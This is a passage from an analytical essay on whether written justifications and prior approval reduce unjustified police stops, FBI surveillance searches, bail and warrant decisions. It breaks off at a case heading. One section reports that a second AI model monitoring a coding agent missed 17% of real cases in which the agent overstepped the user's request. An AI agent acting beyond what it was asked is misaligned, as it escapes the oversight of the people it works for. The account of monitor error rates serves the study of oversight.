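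In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, Mummolo used this sudden change to test whether officers respond to supervision. The city's database held nearly 3.2 million stops from 2008 to 2015, about 830,000 of them for suspected illegal possession of a weapon. Before the memo, officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in about 3.5% of these weapon stops. They found a gun in fewer than 12% of the successful stops, or fewer than one in 200 weapon stops overall.

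Mummolo studied stops for suspected weapons because the discovery of a weapon is hard to fabricate and confirms the officer's specific suspicion. An arrest does not confirm it, since an officer who suspects a man of carrying a gun may arrest him for something else.

### Measuring a jump on one day

Mummolo used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the data before a change and another to the data after it, then measures the gap between them on the day of the change. In simplified form, the model is

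weapon = a + τ × memo + trend(d) + error

Here weapon is 1 if the stop produced a weapon and 0 otherwise, and memo is 0 before 5 March 2013 and 1 from that day on. The variable d is the number of days from the memo, and the trend lets the hit rate drift differently on each side of the date. The coefficient τ is the jump in the hit rate at that date. Attributing the jump to the memo requires assuming that nothing else affecting the hit rate changed suddenly on the same day. This assumption is fairly plausible with daily figures but would be hard to defend with yearly ones.

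The table gives the estimated rise in the hit rate, in percentage points. The controls are the year, the month, the day of the week and the previous day's hit rate.

| Trend on each side of the date | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| None (compares the averages) | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Straight line | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Quadratic curve | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Cubic curve | 1.3 | 1.0 |

All eight estimates are statistically significant. The largest is the least useful, because it includes any effects of other events up to the end of 2015, such as a court defeat for the city, a new mayor and a new police commissioner. Even a rise of one percentage point, from 3.5% to 4.5%, would increase the share of stops justified by their result by more than a quarter. When Mummolo used only the days close to the memo, the estimates were less precise and not always significant, but none was negative.

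### Fewer stops, about as many weapons

The hit rate rose because officers recorded fewer weapon stops, while the number of stops that produced a weapon stayed about the same. On average, officers recorded about 108 fewer weapon stops a day in the 100 days after the memo than in the 100 days before it. Estimates from other models ranged from 31 to 121 fewer stops a day, though the three smallest could be due to chance. The number of stops that produced a weapon did not change significantly in any model.

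If the missing stops had been as likely to turn up a weapon as the average stop, officers would have found nearly four fewer weapons a day, and the simple comparison would have shown the drop. If each had only a 1% chance of turning up a weapon, officers would have found about one fewer a day, a drop too small for the data to rule out. So either officers mostly gave up stops that were unlikely to turn up a weapon, or they made some unsuccessful stops without recording them.

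The number of weapons found fell to a low level in later years. Mummolo can't attribute this to the memo, because too much else had changed, but he can't rule out a delayed effect. He found no surge in homicides after the memo, and the city's annual total stayed near its lowest in decades. He acknowledges it might have been even lower if officers had kept up the stops.

### What the officers were reacting to

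In early 2015, Mummolo interviewed six officers by telephone. One recalled thinking, "They're really watching us now," when the memo came out. Another said that supervisors had previously looked at the notebooks only after an allegation or for a court case. The six did not all agree that scrutiny explained the change. They were also the only officers Mummolo could find who would speak candidly, in a department of more than 30,000.

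The memo's contents support their account, though. Officers were already supposed to write down the details, so the main change was that a superior would receive them. In the threshold model's terms, the memo mostly added scrutiny, but it probably added some paperwork too, since according to the lawyers suing the city, audits had shown that officers often failed to write the notes.

Officers wrote their accounts after the stops, so nobody could use them to prevent those stops. The study therefore tests the effect of expecting review, and it is good evidence that this can discourage poorly justified actions. It can't show how many stops a supervisor would have refused after reading the reasons first, and Mummolo did not assess whether the written reasons met the legal standard.

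The result may also be weaker when a machine supplies the suspicion. A New York officer had to explain his own grounds for a stop, and might have realised before making it that he had none. An officer with a face match can truthfully write that the system flagged the man, without having to think about the grounds himself.

### Whether fewer stops would have been enough

Mummolo offers evidence that the hit rate did not rise simply because officers made fewer stops. In 2012, weapon stops fell sharply, possibly because supervisors relaxed their demands for stops amid growing controversy, but the hit rate barely moved. He concludes that removing an alleged quota would not have been enough without the duty to report.

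Evidence from 2020 suggests the opposite. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?*, by Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, examines the start of the pandemic and the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. Stops fell dramatically and hit rates generally rose, though neither event involved a new rule about written reasons.

Both findings can be right if officers cut strong and weak stops alike in 2012 but mainly weak ones in 2020. The hit rate can rise without any new rule about written reasons, so the case that the memo had an effect depends on when the hit rate jumped.

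### Relabelled stops and unrecorded ones

An officer who searched a man and found no weapon could write on the form that he had suspected burglary. Mummolo looked for three traces that such relabelling would leave:

- Stops for some other suspected crime would have become more common. Instead, they fell in every category.
- More unsuccessful searches would have landed among the non-weapon stops, lowering the share that produced a weapon. That share was only 0.4% before the memo, and it hardly changed.
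- The non-weapon stops would have begun to resemble weapon stops in details such as the suspect's age, the type of location and whether the officer had seen a suspicious object. A statistical model found almost no difference.

These tests make relabelling unlikely, but they are less useful for ruling out that officers stopped people and recorded nothing. Mummolo argues that hiding a stop was riskier than reporting an unsuccessful one, since the person might complain and cameras are common in New York. He also found nearly the same rise among uniformed officers, who made about 70% of the stops and whose names are on display. But if officers hid unsuccessful stops, recorded stops would also fall while the number of weapons found stayed the same, as he observed.

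Later evidence shows that missing records are a real problem in New York. The Legal Defense Fund is a civil rights organisation that has sued over the city's stops. Its *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* reports that recorded stops fell from more than 685,000 in 2011 to about 13,500 in 2019 and under 9,000 in 2021. It attributes the 2021 figure partly to the pandemic and partly to underreporting, and cites a 2024 report by the court-appointed monitor on the extent of the underreporting. By 2024, recorded stops had risen to more than 25,000.

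Since July 2024, a city law has also required police to report milder encounters, in which the person is legally free to walk away. Over the first year, officers put 98% of all encounters in the mildest category, which requires no suspicion of a crime. Many of these were probably ordinary requests for information. But the police had not published figures for this category before, so an officer could have moved a doubtful stop into it without the public data showing the change.

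This evidence gives more reason to doubt the long decline in recorded stops than to doubt Mummolo's estimate for 5 March 2013. To explain the jump on that day, officers would have to have begun hiding stops then, and none of this evidence shows that they did.

### Racial disparities

About 90% of the people New York police stopped from 2008 to 2012 were not white, although more than 40% of the city's residents were white. Earlier researchers had cited the gap in hit rates between racial groups as a sign of bias, and Mummolo found no evidence that the memo closed it. Over the whole period, the hit rate seems to have improved more for white suspects and in whiter neighbourhoods, but the estimates for the days near the memo were too imprecise to confirm this.

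The Legal Defense Fund similarly reports that racial disparities in recorded stops did not change as the number of stops fell. A requirement can therefore spare many innocent people while the remaining mistakes still fall mainly on the same groups. Supervisors who share an officer's assumptions about who looks suspicious may see nothing wrong with the officer's account.

### Reports about pointing a gun

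Some American police departments require officers to file a report whenever they point a gun at someone, even if they don't fire. *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force* (Jennings and Rubado, 2017) combined data on gun deaths caused by officers with information on each agency's policies and local population. It found that agencies with this rule had significantly lower rates of these deaths. In *Want to Reduce Fatal Police Shootings?*, Rubado recommends the rule to agencies that are serious about reform.

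As in New York, the officer writes the report afterwards, so the study measures the effect of expecting a review. If the rule works, it may be because officers who expect to explain themselves draw their guns less readily, so fewer encounters reach the point where someone might shoot. Deaths are also much harder to leave out of the records than street stops, which gives the study an advantage over Mummolo's. An officer could avoid the report by claiming to have kept the gun pointed at the ground, but that would not reduce the number of deaths.

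The weakness of comparing these departments is that they chose their own rules. A chief who requires a report every time an officer points a gun may also train officers better and discipline them more strictly. If better training alone cut deaths by a fifth, and the departments with better training were also the ones that required the report, deaths would be lower in departments with the rule even if the rule itself had no effect. Adjusting for the local population would not solve this, because the difference is in how the departments are run.

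A comparison within one city avoids some of these problems. Campaign Zero, a campaign group, describes research in *Use of force policies associated with less police violence* that linked the introduction of such a rule in Dallas to a "gradual, permanent reduction" in police shootings, especially of unarmed people. However, a gradual fall is harder to attribute to a rule than a sudden one, because other reforms may have taken effect over the same months.

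### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets US agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without getting a warrant for each one. This also captures messages from Americans who write to them. FBI agents can search part of the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address. (The legal term, "U.S. person", also covers permanent residents and some organisations.)

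*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, lists in chronological order several requirements the FBI has introduced that apply before these searches. Reviewers noticed a growing number of improper searches from about 2016, and in 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Constitution. In 2019, the FBI changed its systems to require agents to document a justification for each search for an American.

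The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, publishes the number of searches. The figures below run from December to November. The older count includes every search, while the newer one counts each search term once, however often agents used it.

| Year ending in November | Every search | Distinct terms | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
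| 2020 | 1.3 million | – | New audit office |
| 2021 | 3.4 million | 2,964,643 | Reforms to settings, approvals and training begin |
| 2022 | about 204,000 | 119,383 | Those reforms continue |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 | Escalating penalties for repeated negligence |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 | From April, approval before every search for an American |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 | Approval rule in force all year |

The older figures come from Reuters' *FBI searches of data collected without a warrant nearly triples last year* (2022) and Fox News, both citing official statistics. The Record gives the newer count for 2021, and the remaining figures are in ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

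The change in counting method alone lowers the 2022 total by 41%. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by critics of the programme, mixes the two methods when it gives a figure of about 200,000 for 2022 and then 57,094 for 2023. On the newer count, the total fell by about half between those years. One person can also account for several search terms, since agents might look for a woman by her name, passport number and two email addresses.

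### What the written justification achieved

ODNI did not publish a count for the years before 2019, so nobody can tell from these figures whether searches fell when agents first had to justify them. Searches rose sharply in 2021, though 1.9 million of that year's 3.4 million were part of investigations of foreign cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. More telling, DOJ OIG reported that significant violations continued in 2020 and 2021, while the justification rule was in force.

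The requirement was weaker at first. According to the FBI, agents could use a ready-made justification until autumn 2021, when they began having to write one specific to the case before reading any messages that a search had found. The violations of 2020 and 2021 therefore show that ready-made justifications did not prevent improper searches. The effect of case-specific justifications is hard to separate from that of several other reforms the FBI introduced at about the same time.

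One of those reforms changed a default setting. A routine search of FBI systems used to include Section 702 data unless the agent excluded it, but now the agent has to opt in. The number of distinct search terms fell by 96% between 2021 and 2022, and the FBI gave the new default as one of the reasons, according to The Hill. Such a default can prevent many accidental searches, but it doesn't make agents consider deliberate searches more carefully.

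### What approval added

In April 2024, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act required a supervisor or attorney to approve each search for an American before the agent ran it. This is close to the inspector's form, since the agent writes a justification and someone who can refuse the search reads it first. The number of search terms fell by 90% that year, though the approval rule may not be the cause.

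The dates make this doubtful. The law took effect on 20 April, 142 days into the reporting year. If agents had kept up their 2023 pace, they would have used more than 22,000 terms by then, but they used only 5,518 in the whole year. Much of the fall must therefore have happened before the law took effect. The penalties introduced in 2023 may have contributed, or 2023 may have included a few unusually large investigations.

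There is better evidence that approval, which the FBI at first allowed only attorneys to give, reduced improper searches. DOJ OIG found far fewer violations in the year after the law, and most of those that remained were administrative errors such as typos. PCLOB, the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, also credits prior approval with helping to reduce violations. The contribution of approval alone is unknown, because the same law required the Justice Department to audit every search that the FBI identified as being for an American, and agents also faced new training and penalties. DOJ OIG also warned that one year was too short to show whether the improvement would last.

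Agents ran some searches entirely outside the rules. Just Security reports that in August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter that let agents pick someone from a list of people in contact with a foreign target and read that person's messages. The FBI had not treated this as a search, so agents probably did not record reasons or get approval, and nobody counted or audited these searches. The FBI disabled the filter in early 2025. The effect was displacement, whether or not any agent meant to avoid the rules, and the totals for both 2024 and 2025 are incomplete. The official compliance rate of 98.9% for 2025 covers only searches that the FBI identified as being for Americans.

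### Searches that agents no longer make

Several officials told the inspector general that agents had become too cautious and might be missing signs of serious threats. According to Just Security, some FBI employees described "audit fatigue" from getting approval and keeping records, as well as a fear of discipline. The article argues that a court warrant would solve this, because an agent who asked on weak grounds would at worst be refused. That is a sensible answer to the fear of discipline, but applying for a warrant would also take effort.

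The published figures can't show whether agents are now too cautious, because nobody knows what the searches they didn't run would have found. The Record reports that about 38% of searches in 2024 returned any Section 702 information, compared with 28% in 2025. If these percentages apply to the published totals, roughly 2,100 searches returned something in each year, so the 1,900 or so additional searches in 2025 didn't increase that number.

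That is not a true hit rate, however, because a search can return a message that the agent had no good reason to read, and a search that returns nothing can help clear somebody. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) gives the example of an innocent woman who shares a terrorist's name. It also explains that the FBI runs some searches in batches and counts every term in a batch as a search for an American if any of them concerns an American. A batch of 50 terms with one American therefore adds 50 to the total, so even a small change in how agents use batches could alter the trend.

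### Kentucky's default for bail

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. If a defendant's score was low or moderate, the default was release without any payment. A judge who wanted to demand money had to give a reason when making the decision, though a brief one could be enough. Because people who can't pay stay in jail, the law made judges justify the more coercive choice.

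*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) used records of more than a million Kentucky cases to study the effects of risk assessment on bail. Judges considerably changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. One likely reason is that many of the defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Over time, judges drifted back towards their old habits. The additional releases also came with more missed court dates and more new offences by people awaiting trial.

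Judges may have learned which short phrases would justify a departure from the default, which would explain this drift. Stevenson's results can't confirm this, because judges might also have lost interest in the scores or reacted to a crime committed by a released defendant. Whatever the cause, requiring judges to give a reason did not keep them following the new practice.

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that the gap between white and Black defendants' rates of release without payment widened after the law. This was partly because judges in whiter counties changed their practice more. Judges were also more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends across regions. The two results are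 compatible because Albright studied the first bail decision, while Stevenson studied who ended up in jail.

Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation to be lenient. In borderline cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by roughly 40%. She suggests that it protected judges from blame, because if someone they released committed a violent crime, they could point out that the system had recommended leniency. If so, the law worked largely by making release less risky for judges, and the duty to explain requiring money bail may have mattered little.

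No group of Kentucky judges was given the default without the duty to give reasons, so neither researcher could separate the effect of requiring reasons from the effect of the default. An agency that made inaction the default and required reasons for every arrest would have the same problem evaluating its rule.

### How well each case isolates the requirement

The table ranks the four cases by how confidently one can attribute the result to the requirement itself.

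| Rank | Case | Main reason for the rank | When officials gave reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York's memo | One unexpected order, with daily records on both sides of it | After the stop |
| 2 | Kentucky's bail law | A clear starting date and detailed records, but the default, the score and the reasons arrived together | With the decision |
| 3 | Gun-pointing reports | Separates one rule from others, but departments chose their own rules | After pointing the gun |
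| 4 | FBI searches | Several reforms overlapped, the counting changed and some searches went unrecorded | Before the search, or before reading its results |

The third and fourth places in the ranking are close. The FBI's record is more detailed than the comparison of police departments, and the violations that continued after 2019 are useful evidence about stock justifications. But the FBI's numbers could have fallen for so many reasons that they can't support an estimate of any one requirement's effect.

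The FBI case has the weakest evidence but is the most like the stadium form, because only the FBI required someone to approve a written reason before the action. Congress could have made the evidence much better by introducing the approval rule in half of the FBI's field offices a year before the rest. Mummolo proposes a similar experiment for the police, in which selected departments would adopt a written-account rule.

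## How approval works in practice when requests are many

In 2025 the FBI used about 20 distinct search terms a day for Americans, so supervisors and attorneys across the bureau could give each request some thought. Judges in Utah received nearly 37 search warrant applications a day in 2019, and one judge on duty often had to handle all the applications from a district. The state's computer system records when a judge opens and decides each application, so researchers could measure how long approvals took.

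### Three minutes for a warrant

de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 Utah judges between March 2017 and January 2020. An officer chooses a template, fills in the facts and submits the application, and the system alerts the judge on duty. The clock starts when the judge opens the application and stops at the decision. The table gives the times in minutes and seconds.

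| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

Judges took more than twice as long to deny an application as to approve one. In principle a denial could be quicker, because a judge can stop reading after finding that a necessary element is missing. The researchers infer that judges open an application expecting to approve it. Some of the extra time may also be spent typing, because a judge who approves sends back a mostly pre-filled warrant, while a judge who denies has to give a reason. This extra work discourages denials.

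Judges approved over 93% of applications on first submission and 98% in the end, excluding those that officers withdrew. Of a typical 1,000 applications, judges approved 899 at the first attempt and denied 62, and officers withdrew 39. Officers later resubmitted and won approval for 71 of the 101 denied or withdrawn applications. The 98% figure counts these 71 as approvals even if the officer had to add evidence or narrow the search first. Nobody can now check how many of them improved, because the state did not keep the rejected versions.

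### Whether judges read the applications

The researchers compared the time each review took with the length of the officer's sworn affidavit. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which would take an average adult just over four minutes to read. Judges probably read faster, and they can skip the standard wording and the officer's account of his qualifications. The researchers also used software to isolate the facts of each case, which had a median length of 465 words, or about two minutes' reading. A typical review therefore gave a judge time to read the facts once, with less than a minute left to weigh them and issue the warrant.

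Many reviews were much shorter than the time needed to read the affidavit. Even at 650 words a minute, which is closer to scanning than reading, a substantial share of judges could not have finished it. de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved.

They also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (r = 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this suggests "a perfunctory reading". A regression in his own article is a reason to be more cautious, because every 600 extra words added about a minute of review after allowing for the type of warrant, the district and the judge's background.

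Both results can be right, because a few judges apparently opened an application and left it open for hours. The researchers removed only the 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours, so one 43-hour approval stayed in the data. Times that long can hide a relationship when it is measured with a simple correlation. Judges do seem to have spent longer on longer affidavits, but 600 words a minute is roughly the speed at which people scan a page for particular words.

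Several judges and lawyers suggested innocent explanations for the short times, and the researchers tested the main ones:

- **Routine cases.** Requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood are nearly identical and urgent, and their median approval time was 1:58. Without them, the median for the rest was still only 3:11.
- **Second attempts.** A judge who has already read an application may need to check only the corrected part. Counting first submissions alone raised the median approval time by three seconds.
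- **Near-copies.** Officers sometimes send a batch of applications that differ only in a name or an address. Removing the affidavits that closely resembled others lowered the median slightly.

### What the approved warrants contained

A quick review does no harm if the application is sound, so the researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants. They expected all but a few to be justified, and several did have very weak grounds. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA samples from two suspects. They presumably meant to compare the samples with traces on the gun, but this was not in the affidavit. In another, an officer had traced an illegal video to one person's internet account, and the judge let him search everyone who lived at the address.

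The researchers then took 40 of the 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, excluding blood tests and resubmissions. The affidavits for these warrants were about as long as the others. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which police could enter without knocking. The affidavit had nearly 2,700 words, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it.

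Another judge spent 39 seconds on a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The officer had apparently filled in the wrong boxes, and the system copied his entries into the warrant, which named neither an owner nor a place. Read literally, it allowed the police to take any phone that fitted the description. The researchers think the mistake was probably harmless, but a judge would notice that kind of mistake by reading the warrant once.

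These examples prove that bad applications got through, but not how often. The article does not report how many of the 231 warrants fell short, and the people reading the 40 fast ones knew that judges had rushed them. A better test would mix fast and slow approvals, hide how long each took, and ask several lawyers to assess each one independently.

### The Utah judiciary's reply

In April 2026 the Utah judiciary disputed the study in a statement to KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). The judiciary said it had told the researchers about problems with their methods and inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that they had not made the corrections it suggested. It also said that, by its own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

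An average of 12 minutes is consistent with a median of three. For example, if five reviews take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 minutes, the median is three minutes and the average is 12. The study's own average was about nine minutes without the 17 extreme cases and nearly 23 with them. KSL NewsRadio wrongly described the three-minute median as an average. The median is a better measure of how much attention an ordinary application gets, because one forgotten browser window can add hours to the average without anyone spending more time on the review.

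The complaint about inaccurate data could be more serious, but the statement that the station quoted does not identify the inaccuracies. The article discusses one possible fault. Some judges reported that the software had logged them out mid-review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers found no sign of this, but they concede that their version of the data would probably not have revealed it. Other errors made the recorded times too long, because the clock kept running while a judge answered the telephone.

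### Weak review or strong applications

A 98% approval rate can result from excellent review or from almost none. Two courts could each receive 1,000 applications and approve 980. In the first, officers submit 980 sound applications and 20 bad ones, and the judges reject all 20 bad ones. In the second, officers submit 850 sound applications and 150 bad ones, and the judges reject 20 of the bad ones and approve the other 130. To tell the courts apart, someone has to reread the applications without knowing what the judges decided.

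Officers probably do send mostly strong cases, because they want a quick approval, they learn what judges accept, and a refusal wastes their work. If so, much of the requirement's benefit comes from discouraging applications that would fail, and these don't appear in the records. But that deterrent depends on officers believing that a judge will read what they write. The electronic system has also made it easier to apply. Applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019, which the researchers attribute partly to the lower effort and partly to the growing amount of digital evidence. In the threshold model, less effort would bring in weaker cases, though nobody has measured whether it did in Utah.

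The differences between judges are the best evidence that strong applications do not fully explain the high approval rates. Some judges approved nearly everything, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. Judges take turns on duty, so over time they should receive broadly similar applications. Chance probably accounts for part of the gap, since some judges decided only a few dozen cases. But several officers told the researchers that they had held back applications until a more favourable judge came on duty. That would steer weak cases away from the strict judges and make the gap look smaller than it is.

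A lenient judge may read warrant applications carefully but require less certainty than other judges do. In a 1982 survey, 166 American judges said how certain someone must be to have probable cause, the legal standard for a warrant. Their answers ranged from 10% to 90% and averaged about 45%. Two judges could therefore read the same affidavit with equal care, agree about how likely the search was to succeed, and still decide differently.

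Judges also rarely learn whether they were right. The researchers found no routine way of telling them what a search had turned up. Court challenges provide little feedback either. In a 1983 study of 7,500 criminal cases, defendants asked the court to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%.

Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, acknowledges that nobody knows how long a proper review should take or how many applications deserve approval. He still finds the researchers' concerns persuasive and thinks other states probably have the same problems. His reading seems fair. Utah judges stopped or sent back enough applications to show that their review had some effect, but how much it protected people depended heavily on which judge was on duty.

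### Short reviews before computers

Warrant reviews of about three minutes or less predate electronic applications. In a study published in 1985, Richard Van Duizend and colleagues observed 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds. About 65% took around two and a half minutes or less. The Utah median is nearly a minute longer, but the two figures are hard to compare because the 1985 figure comes from observers watching a small number of proceedings and the Utah figure comes from a computer's clock. Journalists have reported still shorter approvals for some air strikes.

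The number of warrants doesn't fully explain it either. Utah's busiest district, which includes Salt Lake City, received about 15 applications a day, usually with one judge on duty. Spending 12 minutes on each would have taken about three hours. But the same judge also handled arrest warrants, protective orders, bail and first court appearances, and many requests came at night. A plan for human approval that counts only the approval requests will therefore underestimate how rushed the approver is.

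de Figueiredo and colleagues reject the most obvious remedy, a compulsory minimum time, because officers would wait longer while the judge did something else. They suggest more funding for judges, specialist reviewers, and panels of judges for the most dangerous searches. They also propose random audits, in which a second judge would review an hour of a colleague's decisions, and meetings where judges would go over old warrants with police, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Simply telling judges how long they take might help, since those who spoke to the researchers were shocked that any review lasted less than a minute.

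None of these ideas has been tested with warrants. The most useful may be to tell judges what each search found, so they could learn which kinds of affidavit tend to lead to fruitless searches. The results would need careful interpretation, because a justified search can still find nothing, and finding evidence does not make a search lawful if the grounds for it were weak.

### When lawyers read the officers' reasons

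A reviewer's judgment can only be as good as the written reasons it relies on. *Prose and Cons*, by Abrams and Choi, provides the largest test of such reasons, using records from a large, unnamed American city. The city had agreed to monitoring after a lawsuit over its street stops. The plaintiffs' lawyers read the written accounts of 41,332 stops, chosen at random from more than a million between 2014 and 2024. For each stop, a lawyer decided whether the officer had described reasonable suspicion of a crime, considering only what the officer knew before the stop.

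The lawyers found adequate reasons for 80.3% of the stops, but about 8,100 accounts lacked them. When officers also patted someone down for weapons after a lawful stop, the account justified the pat-down 73.6% of the time. Officers knew that a sergeant would check each account for completeness and legality, but for most of the period an inadequate one usually had no consequences. More recently, officers and sergeants have faced retraining and warnings, nearly all of them verbal.

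Officers wrote these accounts after the stops, so the result concerns how officers act when they expect a later review. It suggests that even when officers must give reasons and a supervisor reads them, one account in five can be inadequate if officers face no consequences for failing. In New York, by contrast, the sudden order to submit written accounts seemed to change which stops officers made, and officers there may have expected greater consequences.

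The lawyers' assessments of the accounts don't prove whether a stop was justified, because an officer with a good reason may describe it badly and the lawyers could not check whether an account was true. They also worked for one side of a lawsuit, though lawyers for the city independently assessed 1,311 of the stops and agreed with them on 87%. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two people who each approved 80% of the accounts at random would agree on 68% of them.

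The same arithmetic makes rubber-stamping hard to detect. A sergeant who approved every account without reading it would catch none of the bad stops, but would still agree with the lawyers 80.3% of the time. A law student whom Abrams and Choi trained for the task, and who read the accounts, agreed with the lawyers only 77% of the time. An agency that judged reviewers by overall accuracy would therefore prefer the sergeant.

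Abrams and Choi also trained a language model on part of the lawyers' work and tested it on the rest. It agreed with the lawyers on 87.9% of stops, about as often as the two sets of lawyers agreed with each other. Simple rules did much worse, because officers gave so many different reasons for stopping people that a list of ten or fewer rules would have prevented only a small share of the inadequate stops. A form with a short menu of approved and forbidden grounds would probably miss most of them too.

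### Checking each fact against a file

In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor while carrying out a search warrant at her home. The judge who approved it reportedly signed five such warrants in 12 minutes. A former detective later admitted helping to falsify the affidavit supporting the warrant. A slower reading might not have exposed the lie.

The FBI's Woods procedures, named after the FBI lawyer who drafted them, are meant to guard against untrue or unsupported facts. Since 2001, an agent who wants a secret court's permission to monitor someone in the United States has had to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in the application. The agent and a supervisor both sign to confirm that they have checked it. Few other existing rules come as close to requiring a complete evidence record before the action.

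In March 2020, the Justice Department's inspector general reported on a sample of 29 applications from eight FBI field offices. The FBI could not find the files for four of them and, in three of those cases, did not know whether a file had ever existed. Auditors compared the other 25 applications with their files and found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in every one. The applications averaged about 20 problems each, and the worst had about 65.

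Many of these problems were small, such as a wrong date, and the auditors did not try to judge whether any would have changed the court's decision. The department and the FBI then reviewed the 29 applications. According to the inspector general's full audit in September 2021, they reported 209 errors to the court and considered four of them material. In the same 29 applications, the auditors counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedures. They also found that at least 179 files were missing or incomplete among those for the more than 7,000 applications authorised between January 2015 and March 2020.

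Only four of the errors were material, so the files may have served their main purpose better than the totals suggest. But two people had signed for each application, and their signatures clearly did not guarantee that every fact had a supporting document. This may have lasted so long because the FBI's internal reviewers told field offices in advance which applications they would examine, so agents could add missing documents beforehand. A file that an agent completes for an inspection shows that the evidence exists, but not that anyone had gathered it before asking the court for permission.

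### Approving what an AI agent does

Software developers who use AI agents face the same problem on a smaller scale. A coding agent may ask permission to change a file or run a command dozens of times in an afternoon. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests.

As with the Utah warrants, the figure alone can't show whether people were paying attention. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and the users had asked for the work. But Anthropic took the figure as a sign of approval fatigue, and its other data fit that view. In February 2026 it reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people with about 750 sessions of use.

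The experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That may be sensible for code, which a programmer can usually restore from an earlier version. It would be a poor model for stopping someone's benefits, because an interruption comes after the agent has begun to act.

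Anthropic offers a setting that replaces routine prompts with a second AI model, which checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the user's request. In the company's own tests, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The approval rate doesn't show how many of those 52 a tired human would have caught, so it can't be used to judge whether the model does better.

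### Ten hours of reviewing

An agency can work out in advance whether its approvers will have time to think. If 200 requests arrive each day and each takes three minutes to review, the work takes ten hours, which is more than one person can do in an eight-hour day. If meetings, breaks and other duties leave six hours for reviewing, a lone approver has 1 minute 48 seconds for each request.

| Minutes per request | Hours needed for 200 requests | Reviewers, at six hours each |
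|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 6 |
| 20 | 66.7 | 12 |

These figures assume that requests arrive evenly. If 60 of the 200 come between nine and ten in the morning, two reviewers who spend three minutes on each request will need an hour and a half to clear them. An agency that staffs for the average will therefore rush its reviews most when it is busiest, which for the police may also be when the situations are most dangerous.

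The time it takes to find each bad request depends on how rare they are. Suppose that four of the day's 200 requests should be refused, and that a reviewer who spends three minutes on each request catches two of the four. That is five hours of work for each bad request stopped, which is little time to spend preventing a wrongful arrest but a lot to spend preventing a misfiled document. The reviewer also approves 198 requests a day, and a manager who looked only at the 99% approval rate could not tell whether the work was worth doing.

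Sorting the requests first would leave more time for the doubtful ones. The language model that Abrams and Choi trained could be set to pass 60% of the adequate accounts and about 5% of the inadequate ones. Of 200 accounts like those in their data, about 161 would be adequate and 39 inadequate, so the model would pass about 96 adequate accounts and two inadequate ones. People could then spend nearly six minutes reading each of the other 102 in the same ten hours.

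No human would review the two accounts that the model wrongly passed, and such errors could become more common as officers learned which phrases got an account through. Someone would need to read a random sample of the passed accounts, as the analysts do in Deng's design for fraud checks, to find out whether the errors were increasing.

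## Case reports of harmful automated decisions

Detroit police received a false face match to Robert Williams in March 2019 and arrested him in January 2020. They had ten months to check the match, so lack of time does not explain the weak approval that led to his arrest, although it explains many others. Court files and inquiries can show details of such cases that large studies miss, including who approved the action, what evidence they had, and who already knew of a reason for doubt. These records can also help readers judge, though not prove, whether stating that doubt beforehand would have changed the result.

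### Robert Williams in Detroit

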